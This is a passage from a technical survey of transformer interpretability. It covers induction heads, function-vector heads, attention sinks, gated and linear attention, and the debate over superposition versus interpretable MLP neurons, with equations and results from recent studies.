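The four matrices in the middle multiply out to another vocabulary-sized table. If its largest entries lie on the diagonal, the score is high wherever token $j-1$ is the same as token $i$. This rule doesn't depend on which token it is, so it should work on text the model has never seen. Elhage and colleagues tested this on random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary language statistics could not help, and the heads attended as predicted. The eigenvalues of the matching table and of the OV table were also strongly positive for every induction head. The researchers had chosen these heads for their large K-composition, but that could as easily have come with negative eigenvalues, so the check was not circular.

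Models that add position vectors to the stream can also build an induction head by arithmetic on the positions. In larger models, the matching also draws on MLP outputs and many earlier heads, and finding out why a head attended where it did requires tracing both the query and the key back to their sources. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines induction heads by their behaviour, so a head can qualify without using the circuit above. On repeated random tokens, the head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token and raise that token's logit.

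### Why one layer is not enough

In a one-layer model, the key at "leys" depends only on that token and its position, so it contains no record of "urs". Using several heads does not overcome this limit unless the model grows with the length of the text. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved this in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, where the model must output, for each token, whatever followed its most recent earlier occurrence. If a one-layer transformer with $h$ heads, $m$ dimensions and $p$ bits of precision solves this task on texts of $n$ tokens, then $hmp$ must grow at least in proportion to $n$. With two layers, a fixed number of heads and dimensions is enough, and the precision needs to grow only as the logarithm of $n$.

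In the proof, Alice and Bob each hold part of the input. Alice has a string of $k$ bits, which fill every second position. Bob fills the positions in between with zeros, except for one question mark in front of the bit he wants. The input ends with another question mark, so the correct output is the bit Bob wants. At that last position, each head computes a ratio of two sums over positions, and each sum splits into a part that Alice can compute and a part that Bob can. Alice can send Bob her parts, which take on the order of $hmp$ bits, and Bob can finish the calculation. But Alice does not know which bit Bob wants, so her message must contain enough information to recover all $k$ bits. The argument fails with a second layer because the keys there depend on neighbouring tokens, so Alice can no longer compute her parts without knowing Bob's tokens.

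The theorem describes how the size a single layer needs grows with context length. For a single layer with GPT-2 small's 12 heads and 768 dimensions at 16 bits, $hmp$ is about 147,000, far more than the model's 1,024-token context, so the bound does not rule out that such a layer could do the task. The theorem does explain why adding a second layer requires much less total size than enlarging a single layer. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) extends the positive result by showing that two layers can match on the last $k$ tokens, for any $k$, rather than only the last one.

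### The 2022 case for induction heads

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, the ability of a model to use information in its prompt without any change to its weights. They measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's prediction loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. They studied 34 transformers and tracked many of them through training.

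In models with at least two layers, this measure rose abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4, and then stayed flat. At 0.4 nats, the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times the probability. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training curve showed a bump. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing "Dursleys" and worse at the first appearance of "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had always preceded "Dursley" up to that point in the text. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

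Two events at the same time could share a cause, so the researchers also changed the architecture. They let each head blend the key at position $j$ with the key before it:

$$k_j\;\leftarrow\;\sigma(\alpha)\,k_j+(1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1},$$

where $\alpha$ is a weight and $\sigma$ squashes it to between 0 and 1. This gives a head the shift by one token that it would otherwise need an earlier layer to provide. One-layer models now developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it sooner. The result also weakens a rival explanation that Olsson and colleagues had raised themselves, that the bump marks the moment when a model learns to combine layers in general. A one-layer model has no layers to combine.

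In small attention-only models, ablating the induction heads removed almost all of the in-context learning. Ablations were less conclusive in small models with MLPs. The largest models were not ablated, so the evidence for them is only correlational, from about 15 points in training. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) added a cleaner test in a small two-layer model. Cutting the direct path from first-layer heads to the output lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, so by the end of training those heads contributed to accuracy almost entirely through the second layer.

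Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that a simple equation in batch size and context length predicts when induction heads form, regardless of model size. Whether the heads form at all depends largely on how often and how reliably pairs of tokens repeat in the training text. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, showed that in a simplified model the time induction heads take to form grows with the square of the context length, and that movement along just three directions in weight space accounts for their formation.

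### Which heads matter in larger models

In-context learning more familiarly means few-shot prompting. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a model should answer "Cairo", which an induction head cannot copy because it does not occur in the prompt. In 2023 and 2024 two groups found another candidate mechanism, function-vector heads, whose outputs carry a compact representation of the task. To find them, researchers shuffle the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task, replace one head's output with its average over intact prompts, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer recovers.

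*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Ablating induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy, as earlier studies had reported. But heads with high induction scores also tended to have high function-vector scores. When Yin and Steinhardt spared the top 2% of function-vector heads and ablated only the remaining induction heads, accuracy in models above a billion parameters fell about as much as when they ablated random heads. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing induction heads still lowered accuracy sharply.

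The order reversed in the medium and large models on the loss-based measure that Olsson and colleagues had used. Induction heads mattered more on that measure, though the gap narrowed with model size. Much of the apparent conflict between the studies came from using one name for two measurements. Induction heads remain a good explanation of how models exploit repetition, but the 2022 hypothesis has failed as an explanation of few-shot learning in models with a billion or more parameters.

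Yin and Steinhardt also followed seven models through training. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started as induction heads, and they saw no head change in the other direction. They suggested that induction heads might help function-vector heads develop. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested a related idea by removing the incentive to copy. They trained a billion-parameter model normally and a second one with no training signal on tokens that an induction head could have predicted, about 32% of the total. The second model's accuracy at repeating random tokens was 66% lower. A control that skipped the same number of randomly chosen positions copied almost as well as the normal model, so the drop was not simply due to less training signal.

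| Average accuracy on 34 few-shot tasks | Normal training | No signal for copying |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompts | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Correct answer never appears among the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

Function-vector heads still developed in the altered model, and there was no sudden jump in training. Part of the normal model's score on standard prompts had come from repeating answers in the examples. The experiment shows that the abrupt change in the 2022 training curves is not a necessary stage, but it does not prove that few-shot learning can do without induction heads, because the altered model kept some weak ones.

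Induction takes more than one form. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found heads that copy whole words by attending to the last token of a multi-token word. These heads support tasks such as translating single words, and they work in parallel with the heads that copy individual tokens. When the researchers ablated the token-level heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied exactly.

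In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in three models in the 3-billion-parameter class. One was an ordinary 36-layer model. Another began with four layers and grew to 36 as the researchers duplicated blocks of layers during training. The third applied an eight-layer block twice. Function-vector heads mattered more than induction heads for few-shot accuracy in all three, but the grown and looped models relied more on induction heads than the ordinary one did. The way a model acquires its depth therefore affects how much it relies on each kind of head.

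The grown model also shows how one function can spread over many heads. Its twelve strongest induction heads descended from four heads in the original four layers, and ten of the twelve came from two of those heads. Removing one such head may have little effect because the others do the same job, and methods that decompose attention across heads try to account for this overlap. Components other than heads can matter as much. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that in eight small models, ablating the MLP in the same layer as the top induction head harmed copying about as much as ablating the head, or more. But an MLP transforms every position, so some of that harm may not be specific to copying.

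### Rotary encoding: a different QK matrix at every distance

Instead of adding position vectors to the stream, many later models use rotary encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. The numbers in a query are taken in pairs, and each pair turns at its own speed. Writing $R_i$ for the rotation at position $i$, the score becomes

$$(x_iW_QR_i)\cdot(x_jW_KR_j)=x_i\,W_Q\,R_{i-j}\,W_K^{\top}\,x_j^{\top},$$

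because rotating one way by $i$ steps and back by $j$ leaves a rotation by $i-j$. There is no longer one QK matrix per head but one for every distance. *Positional Encoding via Token-Aware Phase Attention* (2025) writes the same score as a sum of sines and cosines of the distance, with one frequency for each pair of numbers. The OV matrix does not change.

With heads of 64 numbers and the common base of 10,000, the fastest pair makes a full turn about every six tokens and the slowest about every 47,000. A fast pair can therefore single out a particular distance, which is what a previous-token head needs. An induction head has to match tokens at any distance, so it should depend on slow pairs, which barely turn over a short text. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) reported findings consistent with this in Gemma 7B, where some heads used fast pairs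 to attend by position, while slow pairs carried attention by meaning. The paper also disproved a common justification for rotary encoding, that it makes attention fade with distance, by showing that a head can be built to attend most strongly at any chosen distance.

Rotation makes the individual numbers in a query easier to interpret, because each pair of them corresponds to a fixed frequency. Without rotation, these numbers would be as arbitrary as the entries of $W_V$, since $W_Q$ and $W_K$ could be changed together in many ways that leave the scores the same. Rotation rules out most of these changes because they would now alter the scores.

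### Attention that goes nowhere

An induction head that finds no match still has to attend to something, because its softmax weights must add up to 1. Elhage and colleagues saw such heads attend to the first token, whose value vector was small, so the heads added almost nothing to the residual stream. Such attention sinks are very common. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a 15-billion-parameter language model, the first token received 46.7% of all attention, and 83% of the attention in one layer.

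A head can use a sink to reduce its output. If it places a share $s$ of its attention on a token whose value vector is close to zero, its output is about $1-s$ times what it would be if that token were left out and the remaining weights were scaled up to add to 1. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) describes this as an implicit gate on each head. Because a sink can get a large weight but add little to the output, attention weights are a misleading measure of importance. A better measure multiplies each weight by the length of the value vector it applies to.

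Qiu and colleagues gave heads an explicit gate instead. It multiplies the numbers in a head's averaged value vector by factors between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the stream at the current position. They compared several versions:

| Gate | Attention on the first token | Largest activation, average over layers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 |
| One factor for each number in each head | 4.8% | 94 |
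| One factor for each head | 7.3% | 98 |
| Same factors for all heads | 30.1% | 286 |
| Applied to the values before averaging | 29.7% | 125 |
| Factors that do not depend on the input | 36.4% | 471 |
| Factors restricted to between 0.5 and 1 | 45.1% | 892 |

The attention sink nearly disappears only when each head's output can be shut off separately, depending on the current token. This is what we would expect if the sink's function is to let a head do nothing. Gating the values removed most of the very large activations but left much of the sink, so sinks do not require those activations.

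*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that on a task where a head needs to act only at a trigger token, any softmax model that performs well must attend strongly to a sink at all other positions. A model that replaced the softmax with a function that allows all weights to be zero solved the task without a sink. The result depends on the task as well as the softmax. In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) removed almost all of the sink from a tiny model by changing only its training objective. At their scale of about a million parameters, gating did not have the effect that Qiu and colleagues had reported.

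*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that attention sinks concentrate in specialised heads that are often redundant. Sinks can still matter to the model, though, because the paper also cites evidence that removing the start token from a model trained with it can do serious harm.

The gate changes the algebra. With $g_i$ for the factors at position $i$, a head now computes

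$$\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\;x_j\,W_V\operatorname{diag}(g_i)\,W_O,$$

so its OV matrix differs from one position to the next. What a head copies is no longer independent of the token it copies to. This lifts the restriction behind "keep in bay": the gate at "in" could let through the part of "keep" that raises "mind", and the gate at "at" the part that raises "bay". A gate with only one factor per head could not do this, since it rescales everything equally. The price is that researchers can no longer read a head's effect from a single fixed table.

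Sharing weights between heads is a smaller complication. The model that Qiu and colleagues started from has 32 sets of queries but only four sets of keys and values. Eight heads share each set of keys and values, so they read the same part of the stream and differ only in their queries and in where they write the result.

### Layers without ordinary attention

Some current models no longer let a head score every earlier token. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a small additional component, the lightning indexer, which gives each earlier token $s$ a score for the current token $t$,

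$$I_{t,s}=\sum_j w_{t,j}\,\operatorname{ReLU}(q_{t,j}\cdot k_s),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. The model then applies ordinary attention to the selected tokens only. A token that the QK matrix would have scored highly gets no attention if the indexer passes it over, so an explanation of where a head looks has to cover both sets of weights.

*DeepSeek-V4* merges the keys and values of each group of neighbouring tokens into one entry before selecting among the entries. It keeps separate entries only for a small window of recent tokens. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports a revised version of this design in a network of 40 layers. The standard test for induction heads measures the attention weight on a single token, but a head that attends to a merged entry has no such weight for any token in it. Merged entries also resemble the blended keys of Olsson and colleagues, since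 one entry can contain both a token and the one before it. A head in such a layer might therefore need less help from a previous-token head, but this is a prediction from the equations and needs testing.

Linear attention removes the softmax altogether. In its basic form, a layer keeps a matrix $S$ of fixed size, and each token adds the product of its key and its value:

$$S_t=\operatorname{diag}(\alpha_t)\,S_{t-1}+k_t^{\top}v_t,\qquad o_t=q_tS_t.$$

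The factors $\alpha_t$, between 0 and 1, make old information fade. Writing out the recursion shows what remains of the split between QK and OV:

$$o_t=\sum_{j\le t}\Big[q_t\Big(\prod_{s=j+1}^{t}\operatorname{diag}(\alpha_s)\Big)k_j^{\top}\Big]v_j.$$

The bracket is a single number, so each earlier token still contributes a weight times a value. But the weights can be negative and need not add up to 1, so the constraint that leads to a sink under softmax is gone. Each weight also depends on every token between the earlier token and the current one. This dependence is stronger in Kimi Delta Attention, which *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes. Before each token writes to the matrix, the layer retrieves what is already stored under that token's key and adds only the difference between the new value and the stored one. A later token with a similar key therefore overwrites what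 an earlier one stored, and no table of token pairs can give the attention score.

A matrix of fixed size can hold only a limited number of associations. This causes recall failures in models that have no other memory, so designers usually keep some full-attention layers. The AliceAI model has one full-attention layer for every three linear ones. Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, uses linear attention in 69 of its 93 layers. The other 24 use gated attention, and the model has no position encoding, according to Rizwan and colleagues.

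The studies that compared induction and function-vector heads all used models with softmax attention in every layer, the largest with 7 billion parameters, so they don't show which layers perform these functions in a model like Kimi K3. Even in ordinary transformers, no one has yet explained how a function-vector head's QK and OV matrices extract a task from a handful of examples. Researchers identify these heads by the effect of their outputs, whereas for induction heads they can write down the weights that produce the behaviour.

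## MLP neurons and superposition

After attention heads move information to a position, the MLP there transforms it. The 2021 work on transformer circuits left MLPs mostly unexplained. The equations for MLPs are simpler than those for attention, but their individual neurons are harder to interpret, and in late 2026 researchers disagreed sharply about how much harder.

### One fixed vector per neuron

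We can write the MLP in GPT-2 small as a sum with one term per neuron:

$$\text{MLP}(x)=g(xW_{\text{in}})\,W_{\text{out}}=\sum_{k=1}^{3072}g(x\cdot r_k)\,w_k.$$

Here $r_k$ is the $k$-th column of $W_{\text{in}}$ and $w_k$ is the $k$-th row of $W_{\text{out}}$. Neuron $k$ takes the dot product of the residual-stream vector with $r_k$ and applies $g$ to get its activation. It then adds the fixed vector $w_k$, scaled by this activation, to the stream. Multiplying $w_k$ by the unembedding gives the neuron's direct effect on every logit, and $w_j\cdot r_k$ is the virtual weight from neuron $j$ to a neuron $k$ in a later layer.

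We could rotate the residual stream without changing what the model computes, but we couldn't do the same to the 3,072 activations, because $g$ acts on each of them separately and a rotation would mix them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls the directions of such neurons a privileged basis. It therefore makes sense to ask what a neuron represents, though it may not represent any one thing.

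Most current models use gated neurons, usually in a form called SwiGLU. Each neuron reads the stream along two directions, the gate $q_k$ and the "up" direction $u_k$, and multiplies the results:

$$\text{MLP}(x)=\sum_k \text{SiLU}(x\cdot q_k)\,(x\cdot u_k)\;w_k,\qquad \text{SiLU}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged, brings large negative ones close to zero, and never goes below about −0.28. Suppose the gate value is 3, so SiLU gives 2.86. If the up value is 2, the activation is 5.7. If the up value is −2, the activation is −5.7, and the neuron subtracts a multiple of $w_k$ from the stream. With a gate value of −1, the same two up values give only −0.54 and 0.54. A gated neuron can therefore have strong effects of either sign, and researchers often study its positive and negative activations separately, as two poles. Which pole counts as positive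 is arbitrary, because flipping the signs of both $u_k$ and $w_k$ leaves the model's output unchanged.

### Neurons that respond to several things

*DUNE* (2026) describes a neuron in Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model, that responds to both web-page styling and conversational prose, and another that responds to passages about chemistry, biology and software. A third responds to mathematical notation and everyday prose, yet it scored 0.93 on an automated interpretability test, so a neuron that seems to have several functions can evidently still score high.

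The superposition hypothesis is the best-known explanation of such polysemantic neurons. If a model has more features than neurons, it can represent each feature as a direction spread over many neurons. A high-dimensional space has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than exactly perpendicular ones. Each neuron then contributes to many features, which may be unrelated.

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, which is an observation about neurons, from superposition, which is one possible explanation for it. For example, if two neurons represent one feature with the activations (1, 1) and another with (1, −1), both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. But two features fit in two dimensions without superposition, and a rotation would separate them perfectly. Finding a polysemantic neuron therefore does not show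 that the network represents more features than it has dimensions.

### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues built a toy model in which they could watch superposition appear. The input is a list of $n$ features. Each feature $x_i$ is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The model compresses the list into a vector $h$ with only $m$ numbers and then tries to recover it:

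$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\text{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b),\qquad L=\sum_x\sum_i I_i\,(x_i-x'_i)^2.$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction that represents feature $i$, $b$ is a list of constants called biases, and $I_i$ is the importance of getting feature $i$ right. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to reduce the loss $L$.

In a simple example, a model has two dimensions for five equally important features, and every feature that is present has the value 1. The model could give two features perpendicular directions and drop the other three, or it could point the five columns at the corners of a regular pentagon. In the pentagon, every bias is −0.447 and each column has length 1.203, so a column's dot product is 1.447 with itself, 0.447 with either neighbour and −1.171 with each of the two columns further away.

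If only feature 1 is present, $W^{\top}h$ is (1.447, 0.447, −1.171, −1.171, 0.447). The two values of 0.447 are interference, since features 2 and 5 are absent. Adding the bias gives (1, 0, −1.618, −1.618, 0), and the ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the model recovers the input exactly. The model no longer recovers the input exactly when two features are present.

| Features present | Output $x'$ | Squared error |
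|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (1.45, 1.45, 0, 0, 0) | 0.4 |
| 1 and 3 | (0, 0.45, 0, 0, 0) | 2.2 |

In the last row, the output misses both features that are present and includes one that is absent. Superposition therefore lowers the loss only when features are rare enough that they seldom occur together. If each feature is present in 5% of inputs, the pentagon's expected loss is about 0.03, compared with 0.14 for a model that keeps two features and outputs the best constant for the other three. If each is present in half of the inputs, the pentagon's loss is about 1.5 and the other model's is 0.75.

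The trained models behaved in line with this arithmetic. With 20 features of decreasing importance and five dimensions, a version without the ReLU always kept the five most important features. The version with the ReLU did the same when features were common, but as features became rarer it represented more of them, beginning with the less important ones. It first put features in opposite pairs, with one direction the negative of the other, and later used more complicated arrangements.

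This shows that training can produce superposition, but the researchers invented the features. Also, no nonlinearity acts on the individual entries of $h$, so in that respect $h$ is more like the residual stream than a layer of neurons.

### Computing is more expensive than storing

A layer that only stores features has to keep them distinguishable, but one that computes in superposition must also produce more new features than it has neurons. Some neurons must therefore help compute more than one feature. Elhage and colleagues showed that computation in superposition is possible in limited cases, using small circuits that compute absolute values.

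An MLP layer can use superposition to compute the logical AND of every pair of input features, even when there are many more pairs than neurons. Suppose each neuron is assigned a random subset of the features and activates only when at least two of them are present. A later layer can then estimate whether features A and B are both present by averaging the neurons whose subsets contain both. If few features are present at a time, other pairs rarely activate many of those neurons, so the average is close to correct. Every neuron in this layer is polysemantic, and no description of a single neuron would reveal the AND of A and B.

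The number of features that $n$ dimensions can store with little interference grows exponentially with $n$, but a layer of $n$ neurons can compute far fewer, as a counting argument suggests. There are $m!$ ways to reorder $m$ features, so a layer's weights must contain about $m\log m$ bits to specify one of them. A layer of $n$ neurons that reads from $n$ dimensions has about $n^2$ weights, each holding a few bits, so $m\log m$ can be at most a constant times $n^2$. Adler and Shavit proved in 2024 that $n$ neurons can compute at most on the order of $n^2/\log n$ features, and they gave a construction for ANDs of pairs that comes close to this bound. Hänni and colleagues showed in the same year that a deep network of width $d$ can emulate a sparse logical circuit of width about $d^{1.5}$ if it uses some layers to remove interference.

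For 3,072 neurons, $n^2/\log_2 n$ is about 800,000, though the true limit depends on constants that the formula omits. These bounds therefore allow real MLPs to compute in superposition, but they do not show that training finds such solutions.

Storing facts is another reason for neurons to be shared. Linking each of $F$ names to one of $F$ answers takes about $F\log F$ bits, and earlier studies had found that language models store facts at close to that rate. In *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed how to construct an MLP that achieves this rate by setting its weights directly, without training. A Hebbian memory stores links the way linear attention does, by adding up products of keys and values. Their MLPs work inside transformer blocks, and the researchers can edit a fact without retraining. In an MLP like this, no fact needs its own neuron. Garcia and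 colleagues know where the facts are because they put them there, but a trained model may store its facts differently.

### The case that neurons are clean

By 2023 most of the field had given up on interpreting single neurons. An Anthropic study of a one-layer model scored neurons for interpretability from 0 to 14, and the median score was 0. An OpenAI project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders instead.

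Nick Cammarata, who started that OpenAI project, also co-wrote the 2020 essay that made the cat-and-car neuron famous. In October 2026, he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field, himself included, had misread the evidence. The essay had shown a car feature apparently hidden across a set of dog neurons. He now says that no later neuron reads that combination, so nothing was hidden there. He also retrained image models with an improved architecture and found that nearly all of their last-layer neurons became easy to interpret.

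For language models, his main evidence is preliminary audits of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. He estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand about 2–4%. The model has about 1.6 million neurons, so 2–4% of the poles is between 65,000 and 130,000.

Cammarata proposes an alternative to superposition called recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one pattern and extends to neighbouring ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last patterns would call the neuron polysemantic, but the intermediate step makes it easy to understand how they are related.

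The percentages depend on judgement, as he acknowledges. A neuron for the *Titanic* also activates weakly on other voyages and on steam engines, and somebody has to decide whether those are the same job. The percentages also depend on counting each pole separately, so a neuron whose two poles have unrelated jobs counts as two clean poles. In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, the simplest form of superposition was two features on opposite ends of one direction, which an audit by pole can't rule out.

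Cammarata works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools and so has a commercial interest in finding that models are easy to interpret. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership, and OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. These commercial interests are a reason to look for replications by others, though they aren't evidence that the results are wrong.

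In November, Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a more technical study of another Alibaba model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In each layer of this mixture-of-experts model, a router chooses which MLPs, or experts, process a token, and the chosen experts contain 4,096 neurons in total. The researchers kept the 7.8% of these neurons with the strongest activations on each token and set the rest to zero, which raised the loss by 2.9%. They also report restoring the model's reasoning with double-negative activations, the small positive values that arise when a neuron's gate and up values are both negative, so not all small activations are dispensable.

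To find out what the strong activations do, they traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped these small circuits into what they call modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of the causal effect. One exception is a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes, possibly because "Colorado" and "tornado" both end in "-ado".

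AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and the researchers tested the descriptions. Given only a description, a judge model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easy because a neuron for Colorado will seldom fire on random text, so the broader description "American place names" could also score well. In a harder test, the model used activations simulated from the description in place of the real ones. This repaired 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, where 100% is the most that any simulation could have repaired. Agents could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. These last two results are better evidence that the descriptions capture something real, but the simulation result applies only to strong activations.

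### Judging a neuron by what it writes

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap, working at Anthropic, used the J-lens to read what each neuron adds to the residual stream rather than what activates it. They tested the results by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In their example, neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct contributes "John" both when the prompt is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about the writer of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John. The neuron looks polysemantic from its inputs, but its output is the same in both cases.

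The study takes up three objections to neurons:

| Objection | What Shone and Dunlap found |
|---|---|
| One neuron fires on several unrelated inputs | In about 1% or fewer of sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once |
| The representation of a concept changes from layer to layer | A neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers |
| Facts are spread over many neurons | It usually takes changing many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represent related concepts |

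Because the first row says "at once", a neuron that helps with chemistry in one text and with software in another would pass its test, as long as only one of the two concepts was involved each time. Many researchers would still call that neuron polysemantic. Knowing what it does in one context may be enough to trace a single answer, but not to interpret the weights without reference to any particular text, because the same output weights serve both concepts.

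The third row is also relevant to fact storage. A model can recall many facts by combining a smaller number of neurons like the one that contributes "John", none of which is specific to one fact. Garcia and colleagues constructed memories that can store a fact without any readable neuron, so this isn't the only possible arrangement. Shone and Dunlap's evidence favours readable neurons for the facts they traced.

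Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons they selected without any training generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also found that the neurons' output vectors steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

Other groups had already found neurons useful. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Arora and colleagues, who traced how a model makes verbs agree with their subjects. Their circuits of raw neurons were about as sparse and as faithful as circuits of sparse-autoencoder features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) studied transcoders, second networks trained to reproduce an MLP's output through sparsely active features.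 Many of the learned features matched single neurons, reading and writing in the same directions and activating at the same times. This is good evidence that the neuron directions are special, because nothing forced the transcoder to learn them.

### The replies

The sparsity result of Tigges and colleagues came from one model, so the most direct reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), tested 23 open models. It measured how many neurons each model needed per token, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. The models had from 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Six used mixtures of experts, and the other 17 were dense, meaning that every token passes through all of the neurons.

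In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. The share fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose about twentyfold.

| Dense family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
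| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models start with a lower loss, so a 2.9% rise is a smaller absolute amount and allows less to be removed. This may explain part of the increase, but it is unlikely to explain a factor of 20.

The falling share fits an earlier finding by Voita, Ferrando Monsonis and Nalmpantis that larger models have more dead neurons and more neurons that detect single tokens. The rising number suggests that sparsity alone won't keep explanations short. It doesn't contradict Cammarata's estimate, however, because a model could use 286,000 neurons on a token even if each had exactly one function.

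The group also questioned the figure for Goodfire's model. Each layer of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues had left it untouched. When its neurons are included, the procedure keeps about 18% of the active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, 12% were enough to stay within the 2.9% limit.

Expert neurons look unusually selective because their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router with a standard clustering algorithm to group the tokens, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore comes from sorting the tokens beforehand. It has not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

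*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) objects to the choice of texts, because researchers want interpretability mainly for novel and dangerous situations, and results on familiar text may not carry over. It proposes tests on gibberish, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, system prompts, attempts to bypass safety training, and new patterns that a model must learn from its prompt. These tests are reasonable, since ordinary text is unlikely to reveal a neuron's rare second mode.

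Some researchers continue to reject the neuron as a unit of analysis. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, published at Anthropic in August 2026, Turner, Wu and Batson start from the premise that each neuron contributes to several features, depending on the context. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an image model from 2012, the most important principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) gave more complete explanations than the most important neurons. Participants in a user study also found the components easier to interpret. Results from such an old image model are little evidence about current language models. The mixed neurons in Gemma 3 270M are more relevant, but inneratom-ai found a larger share of active neurons in that model than in the others it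 studied, and neurons in larger models may well be less mixed.

### Crowded streams and separate neurons

The evidence for superposition and the evidence for clean neurons may concern different parts of the transformer. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that a typical trained model compresses features in the residual stream, roughly as the toy model does, but not in its MLP neurons. She limits the claim to models at or near full capacity, since a model with spare capacity doesn't need to compress features anywhere.

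One of her reasons is that the residual stream needs compression much more. GPT-2 small has 48 neurons for each dimension of its residual stream, so even if every neuron represented only one feature, the stream would have to carry more features than it has dimensions.

Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would produce too much noise. A neuron that reads from a residual stream in superposition already receives some interference, and its nonlinearity can remove small amounts of it, as the bias and ReLU did in the pentagon. If the neurons also computed in superposition, reading out each result would add more interference, and the next layer would receive both. She thinks correcting these errors would probably not be worthwhile. The deep construction of Hänni and colleagues does include such correction, so it is possible in principle. Whether trained models learn to do it is an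 empirical question.

Her remaining reason comes from parameter decomposition, a method that splits a model's weights into simpler parts. It yielded fewer active parts in the MLPs than there are neurons, whereas computation in superposition should produce more. This supports her view only to the extent that the method is reliable, because a decomposition that failed to separate some functions would also yield too few parts.

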